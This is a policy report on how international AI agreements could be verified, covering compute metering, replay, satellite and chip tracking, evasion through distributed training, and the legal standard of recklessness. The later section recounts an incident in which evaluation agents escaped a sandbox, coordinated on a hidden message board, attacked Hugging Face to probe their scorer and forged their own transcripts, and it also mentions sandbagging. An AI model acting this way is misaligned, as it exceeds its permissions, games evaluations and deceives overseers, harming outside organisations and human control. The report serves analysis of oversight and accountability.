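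Power meters are a cheaper way to look for undeclared work at a declared site. An inspector uses the site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing the chips did, and compares the estimate with the declared total. But climate models and other scientific computing also use a lot of power, so they could cause false alarms, and Ansari found no published figures for how often this method raises one.

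Small errors also matter at this scale. One current project aims to estimate compute from power use to within 10%. For Larkfield, a 10% error would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a second model above the EU's threshold.

### Prototypes in 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools that could help countries slow AI development together, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

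The start-up Lucid Computing is working on a test site with a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit devices to two servers, which hold 16 H100 chips in total, to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. They aim to finish within 18 months.

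Lucid Computing says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody yet knows how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also cites an assessment by Amodo that found good progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. Amodo rated the security of the computers that would do the replaying as "not on track", and found that nobody had begun to test replay against determined attackers.

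Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a simpler method, which is to limit the speed of the network between servers. Larkfield might declare that a data centre only runs finished models for customers. Training requires servers to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a model doesn't, so the limit should prevent large training runs there without disturbing the customers.

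The researchers tested this on two servers with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while generating text, images and video stayed below one megabyte a second, apart from a burst when the model first loaded. They then simulated cheating by training with DiLoCo, a method that needs much less communication. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at a limit of one megabyte a second.

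The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, with only four chips. The monitoring software took a reading only every 15 seconds, and in the simplest version the inspector has to trust the developer's claim that the readings are complete. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see better low-communication training methods as the main threat to the idea.

### Inspecting a site without taking its secrets

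Technical devices still need people to inspect them. Inspectors at Larkfield's data centre might count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and follow the cables to check that none bypasses a tap. Under Cankaya's design, both sides would also continuously monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Much of this resembles nuclear inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents one by one. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that governments can later admit inspectors without exposing that equipment.

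An inspector needs Larkfield's model, code and data for a replay, but these are the company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this purpose. During training, Larkfield's machines would produce hashes of everything they used. Larkfield would later send encrypted copies to the neutral centre, where the hashes would prove that the copies matched what was used in training. The inspector would supply tests that Larkfield couldn't see or prepare for, and both sides would learn only the results.

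This would require Larkfield to send its model to a building that a rival government helps run. Cankaya's design avoids this by keeping everything at Larkfield's own site. Network taps send the inspector only hashes. When the inspector asks to check a random sample, Larkfield feeds the original data into an isolated room that holds two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. Both sets repeat the calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their answers match.

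Larkfield might worry that the inspector's computers would leak secrets along with the result. The design sends every outgoing signal through an optical splitter, a simple glass device that gives Larkfield an identical copy. A rigged computer could still leak one bit of information through a deliberate fault, so both sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

Cankaya chose parts that are mostly already on sale, and wants installation to take weeks or months and cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware. These are a working draft's goals, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya gives each side its own computers because arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival governments could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

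### Staff as a source of evidence

A project's staff may know things that sensors can't detect, such as why a manager ordered a change to the records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They suggest that staff report confidentially and only about a narrow set of violations, which would limit the risk to legitimate secrets.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew that Larkfield's declaration was false and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But a company planning to cheat would pick people it trusted. In a state project, whistleblowers might also fear prison, and their chance of reporting could be close to zero.

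Inspectors could also interview staff, which doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information. They could question engineers separately about when a training run began, how many chips it used and what went wrong, and compare the answers with the run's records. Well-rehearsed staff could still lie. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them. Harack and colleagues would combine evidence from staff with technical checks, because they don't think staff evidence alone is reliable enough to support an agreement.

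### How ready each method is

| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and power meters | In use, but give only rough estimates | None for rough checks (Ansari) |
| Confidential computing | Available on some leading chips | Could spread quickly, but needs testing against state attackers (Harack and colleagues) |
| Replay of training or use | Amodo is building a one-rack pilot | 18 months to attack a small pilot (Lucid Computing) |
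| Network taps | Prototypes | Perhaps several months for external devices (Harack and colleagues) |
| Limits on network speed | Works on four chips | Basic version is straightforward to install (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) |
| New compute meters inside chips | Only proposed | Five and a half to eight years (Ansari) |
| Neutral data centre | Only proposed | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
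| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established in other fields | Comparatively quick to set up (Harack and colleagues) |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites. For AI in weapons, they expected verification to remain limited even after five years. The 2026 prototypes fit this timetable, but they are small, and most of the five years' work remains to be done.

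### Accurate records of dangerous models

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, an inspector could still be unsure whether a project is safe, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Governments can verify that a model stayed below a compute limit or scored below a set level on a test, but they also need to work out whether the limit or test addresses the danger.

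In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case, meaning its evidence that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough. Cankaya argues that inspectors can learn little from total compute about whether a developer is following more detailed rules, such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud. They would need evidence about individual tasks to check that.

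Verification makes safety tests more trustworthy because, without it, Larkfield could submit a weaker model for testing and keep the dangerous one for itself. Hashes from the training run would show that the tested model was the one Larkfield had trained. They wouldn't show whether the model had deliberately underperformed in the tests. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open problems in evaluating models.

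## Could an undeclared project be found?

Checks at declared sites start from a registry entry. The difficulty of finding a project without one depends mainly on the project's size. A new data centre drawing several hundred megawatts is very hard to hide, but a disguised building with 20,000 chips might escape notice. Those chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

### Satellite images and building permits

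Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start from news reports, company announcements and older databases, then look for each site in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Building and air-quality permits show the number of generators and sometimes the owner's name and the floor plans.

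This works well on sites that nobody is hiding. Where the researchers could check their cooling estimates against another figure, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they also came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The first version of the list, in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 the share had risen to 46%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites. But the 46% estimate has a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the list could cover about a third of the world's capacity or most of it.

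Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW may be missing and could together hold a lot of computing power. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Overhead images also don't show who is using the machines. For a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as possibly owning and using the chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little.

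Smaller sites are harder to detect, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The paper cites a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. It concludes that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if the owners weren't hiding them, but that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed. The 10 MW detection threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

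Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that commercial satellites could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Recognising a disguised site is harder than photographing it, and the best time to recognise one is during construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, reached this conclusion about data centres on the seabed. They consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place because large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. They worry more about an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

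### Looking for 28 megawatts

20,000 hidden chips would draw about 28 MW day and night, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The table compares this with other sites. Its figures for the four AI data centres are Epoch AI's estimates and leave out cooling, so the centres' full consumption is higher.

| Site | Power |
|---|---|
| Hidden site with 20,000 chips | 28 MW |
| Average of 137 US cryptocurrency mines | 75 MW |
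| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China | 170 MW |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 824 MW |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW |
| Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW |

The hidden site would use less than 3% as much power as the largest one. Its steady load would be unusual for an office block, where consumption falls at night, but normal for smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, which run around the clock. A large aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts.

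*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how many American sites could hide the power use of secret computers within their normal electricity use. It assumes that a treaty already covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Any other site counts as a possible host if its average load is more than five times that of the hidden computers, so a site hiding 30 MW of computers would have to draw more than 150 MW on average. It then estimates how many inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site.

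Finding an undeclared project through random inspections could take years. If 400 factories qualified and one of them held the chips, inspectors would have to visit 380 for a 95% chance of finding it. The draft treaty on superintelligence lets the agency make at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so 380 visits in one country would take 19 years. If the developer split the chips among ten of the 400 factories, about 100 visits would give the same chance of finding at least one group. But smaller groups of chips could be hidden in more places, so inspectors might have more than 400 sites to check.

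Inspectors could narrow their search by starting with factories whose electricity use had risen without a rise in output, or with recent buyers of industrial chillers. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site. The main weakness of power data is that outsiders need the host country's electricity companies to share it. A site with its own generators might not appear in that data.

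### Counting the chips

Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer and use memory from three companies, so inspectors could count new chips fairly easily. Finding the ones already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 50 sites like the one in the example.

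Even a register that covered 99% of those 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000, enough for ten hidden sites. An inspector also can't locate a chip just by knowing which company owns it.

Chips are hard to count after they are sold, as estimates of smuggling show. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

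Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one probably sells, which gives about 700,000.

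It is reassuring that the two methods agree, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be 10% or 80%.

Comparing the importing and exporting countries' trade records can help find an undeclared project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Public documents alone reveal much less. The investigative group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says the true totals are almost certainly higher.

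These smugglers didn't face a global register in which buyer and seller both confirmed every sale. Such a register would make new smuggling harder, but the chips already smuggled could fill 33 hidden sites, and their owners would have little reason to declare them to a body that shared its records with Washington. National totals are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing power rented abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An inspector with only that estimate couldn't notice 20,000 missing chips.

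### Insiders and intelligence agencies

A hidden site needs staff, any of whom could reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A secret project of similar size would need technicians close by, as well as researchers, electricians and guards.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests whistleblower channels and interviews. It also suggests that investigators trace payments for chip rentals and recruitment, or pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project. Investigators might also notice which researchers have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on an atomic bomb.

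Human sources offer the best chance of finding sites too small for satellites to detect, but small sites also employ fewer people who could report them. As AI agents take over more research and programming, a secret project may need even fewer staff.

National intelligence agencies can combine spies and intercepted messages with satellite images, but nobody outside them knows how small a site they could find. An international body would probably have no spies of its own and would depend on tips from its members, who might stay silent to protect a source or an ally. It could at least protect its members' right to look for undeclared projects. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference.

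### A smaller target every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, slightly higher than the estimate McKernon and colleagues cite. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement restricting research would slow this to 1.5 times a year. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train a model as good as 20,000 chips can train today, in the same time.

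| Years from now | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 chips, 28 MW | 20,000 chips, 28 MW |
| 1 | 6,700 chips, 9.3 MW | 13,300 chips, 18.7 MW |
| 2 | 2,200 chips, 3.1 MW | 8,900 chips, 12.4 MW |
| 3 | 740 chips, 1.0 MW | 5,900 chips, 8.3 MW |

At today's pace, the site's power use falls below 10 MW, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, within a year. At the slower pace, it takes about two and a half years. Newer chips would reduce power use further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. A hidden project would have to smuggle in new chips to benefit from this, but it could use better methods on its old ones.

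Alternatively, the developer could keep all 20,000 chips and train a better model. If training methods keep improving at today's pace, in two years the site could do the work of 180,000 chips using today's methods. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want an agreement to restrict research as well as chips. Restricting research is the part of their plan that would interfere most with ordinary science, because a better training method may be only a few lines of mathematics.

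### Training spread over many small sites

Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo let separate groups of chips work for longer before combining their results. A developer could therefore divide a training run among many sites that are each too small to require registration.

Rahman, who works at the institute that published Scher and colleagues' agreement, simulated an attempt to evade it. In the simulation, a developer who kept every site within the agreement's limit of 16 H100s, the strictest in the literature, could still exceed the training thresholds in the agreement, the EU's AI Act and California's law. The hardware needed to reach the EU's threshold this way would cost about $31 million, about three times as much as using a single site. California's threshold is ten times higher, but reaching it would cost $3.8 billion, because the method becomes very inefficient as the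 number of sites grows.

The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 groups of chips and models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the estimates are uncertain for very large runs. They are more convincing for runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and anyone setting a registry's thresholds that low should assume that developers could evade it this way.

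Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, combined results only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Rahman prefers chip tracking and whistleblower programmes. A scattered training run wastes some of its computing power, so it needs more chips in total, and someone has to buy and look after them. He recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, because a cluster with little memory can't hold a large model.

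A developer could also rent the computing power and split the run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small customer. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay under the cash-reporting limit. Cloud companies could detect such a split by sharing customer records, which they don't normally do. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, within a decade outsiders may no longer be able to see frontier training runs. A registry would then depend mostly on its count of chips.

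### Untracked chips and military sites

Counting AI chips requires knowing every factory that makes them. Huawei designs its own AI chips and has them made by another Chinese company, so a register based on Nvidia's sales would miss them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's own factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

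A small share of chips can still be enough for a hidden project. If Nvidia made the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, 4% would be 400,000, enough for 20 hidden sites. But chip factories are too large and complex to hide, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect secret production of frontier AI chips in the next few years. Inspectors could count Huawei's chips at the factory if China joined the registry, but otherwise the registry would have to rely on estimates.

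Undeclared projects are harder to find at military sites, because secrecy is normal there. A base already has fences, guards and closed airspace, and a new windowless building there could have many purposes. The base may also have its own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. One such reactor could supply several times the power needed by the 28 MW site without drawing on the public grid.

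Satellites can photograph a suspect building, but confirming what is inside requires an invitation or a treaty right to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including military bases. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such a demand is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

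### Iraq's secret programme

In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the uranium that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. But they went only to the buildings where Iraq said it kept nuclear material. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at sites elsewhere.

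The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector described part of it. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away huge electromagnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had been using these magnets to enrich uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies had been looking for more modern equipment. A developer who can't get the best chips might likewise use older ones that inspectors don't track.

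The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that signs has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research, every building on a nuclear site, and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries. The IAEA declares that it has found no sign of secret nuclear material anywhere in a country only if the protocol is in force there.

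An AI version would cover chip purchases, large power connections and data centre construction, as well as declared training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest copying another IAEA practice, in which inspectors check a building's design for hidden rooms. Short-notice inspections would work fairly well against a large AI site. Twenty thousand H100s fill about 2,500 servers weighing more than 300 tonnes in total, so the owner would struggle to remove them in a day. But if the data centre were already empty, inspectors could not learn what the machines had computed by wiping its surfaces.

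Iraq also shows that accusations can be wrong. In 2002 the American and British governments said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors went back, found no evidence of this, and were right. An AI body would need its own inspectors to clear innocent countries as well as catch guilty ones.

### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used it to make insulating foam, and the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Countries reported almost no production. But in 2018 Montzka and others reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air had been falling much more slowly since 2012 than it should have. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

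A year later, Rigby and others used measurements from one station in South Korea and another in Japan, along with wind models, to trace the gas to its source. They found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas, and China's government inspected factories and punished offenders. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level.

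Scientists caught this violation without entering China or relying on its declarations. CFC-11 has no natural source, so any in the air must have come from a factory or an old product. A station hundreds of kilometres away can measure it because it lasts about 50 years in the air and spreads around the world.

AI training produces nothing similar. The chips turn electricity into heat, which is the same as the heat from any other machine and soon disperses. Backup generators give off the same exhaust whether they power a data centre or a hospital. No distant station can detect that a computer has trained a model, so investigators have to find the building, the chips or the people. Even with CFC-11, about six years passed between the rise in emissions and Rigby's paper, and nobody has located the source of the whole increase.

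### Before the run is over?

Six years would be far too slow for AI, because the 20,000 chips could finish even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* calculates that a similar number of chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days by using less precise arithmetic, which they do twice as fast.

A developer wouldn't normally train for that long. Someone who starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, can overtake a run that takes too many months. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

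T = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so a threefold increase each year counts as 1.10. Rahman's current rates are 0.31 for hardware, 1.10 for software and 1.25 for spending. They add up to about 2.67, so T is 0.37 years, or four and a half months. Under a strict agreement that slowed all three, T would be about two years. This would make longer secret runs worthwhile, but also give investigators more time to find them.

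Suppose that all the sources of evidence together have a 5% chance each month of exposing the project. The chance of exposure is then about 21% over a training run of four and a half months and 71% over a run of two years. If investigators could also detect 18 months of construction before the shorter run, its chance of exposure would rise to 68%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why a registry should record data centres and chip deliveries long before training starts.

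Detection also has to leave time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers. If one side cheats, the other has to notice early enough to restart its own work and recover its position. As the time available for this shrinks, both sides need more monitoring to deter cheating, which raises costs. In the model, the agreement may stop being worth keeping even while one side is still ahead of the other.

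Finding the site after training has ended is still useful, but less so than in the nuclear case. Inspectors can weigh and remove enriched uranium, but a model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive. Inspectors who arrived a week late could seize the chips without knowing whether they had every copy of the model. They might get another chance to find the project, because whoever kept a copy would again need thousands of chips to run it on a large scale.

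## When is an AI project reckless, and who could prove it?

If inspectors find an undeclared data centre, they only need to show that its owner failed to register it. Recklessness is harder to prove, because an enforcement body would have to show that the people running a project knew about a serious risk and went ahead without a good enough reason.

### The legal meaning of recklessness

Many US states have based their criminal laws on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk but should have. Someone can usually break a fixed rule without being reckless or negligent. For example, a driver who exceeds the speed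 limit because of a faulty speedometer has still broken the law.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, tests a model's hacking skills on machines that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. The model escapes and damages a hospital's computers. If an engineer had warned the managers about a hole in the barrier and the managers carried on to save a week, they were reckless. If nobody had checked the barrier, they were probably negligent. If the law banned hacking tests on any machine that could reach the internet, Larkfield broke the law in either case.

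Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on the cost of avoiding it. In a 1947 negligence case, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a better barrier would cost Larkfield $5 million and an escape would do $2 billion of damage. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 million and Larkfield should pay for the barrier. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $20,000, far less than the barrier would cost. Engineers in older industries can estimate such probabilities from past accidents, but AI developers have had so few accidents that two honest experts could disagree by a factor of 1,000.

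A treaty would also need its own definition of recklessness, because countries define it differently. Chinese criminal law has no separate category for it. It treats someone who foresees harm and lets it happen as acting intentionally, and someone who foresees harm but too readily assumes it can be avoided as negligent. A developer who knew of a danger and trusted weak safeguards might therefore be reckless under California law but negligent under Chinese law.

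### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing a definition of recklessness. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

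METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through a message board. They had built the board inside a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

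Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

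The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for investigators because the transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did.

A charge of recklessness would depend on what people at OpenAI knew. The fullest public account is OpenAI's own technical report, published in August.

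| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the software store, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
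| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7–10 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet through a different weakness | Restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert on 19 July and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

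### Was OpenAI reckless?

The strongest evidence for recklessness is the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after responders had found that agents controlled the software store. OpenAI also had a precaution available, since it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. And the company helped create the danger, because its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

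In OpenAI's favour, before restarting it removed the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then found another flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On this account, OpenAI looks more negligent than reckless, although internal emails could change that.

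Much depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated them. OpenAI's account would be a good defence under that rule. But in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Together, the team that saw the internet access in May, the responders in June and those in July knew a great deal.

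An enforcement body would probably need this second approach, because otherwise companies could protect themselves by keeping bad news from managers. The drawback is that a company could be judged reckless even though no single person saw the whole risk. Requiring a named manager to approve any restart after an escape would largely solve this, because that person would have to read the evidence first.

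### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

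*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" models without adequate safeguards. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Proving that a reasonable company would have foreseen the attack would establish negligence at most. Recklessness requires proof that OpenAI was actually aware of the risk. California can win its unfair competition claim without proving that, so a victory would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had been reckless.

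Smalley reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't know this could happen. But if few of those incidents did any damage, it could argue that it had reason to think the next one would be harmless too.

OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Its rivals have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

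Following common practice is a weak defence against an accusation of negligence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. Common practice is a better defence against an accusation of recklessness, which requires a gross deviation from normal conduct. If OpenAI is right about its rivals, the case for a rule covering every laboratory becomes stronger.

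### Who gets the evidence?

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. METR and Redwood, whom OpenAI invited, spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

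If California's account is accurate, the invited researchers learned more about the agents than officials with legal powers did. But OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents during training, its own inquiry and its planned fixes from their investigation, so METR could not judge how managers had handled the warnings. METR also says its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report, though it stands by its findings.

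The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A body judging recklessness would also need emails, meeting notes and sworn testimony to find out who had received which warning. It would need legal powers to obtain this evidence, which is the kind a company is least likely to hand over voluntarily.

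### Bright lines

An enforcement body could avoid much of this by punishing breaches of fixed rules. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call describes dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation but leaves the choice of lines to governments. With less than a month left, they have reached no such agreement.

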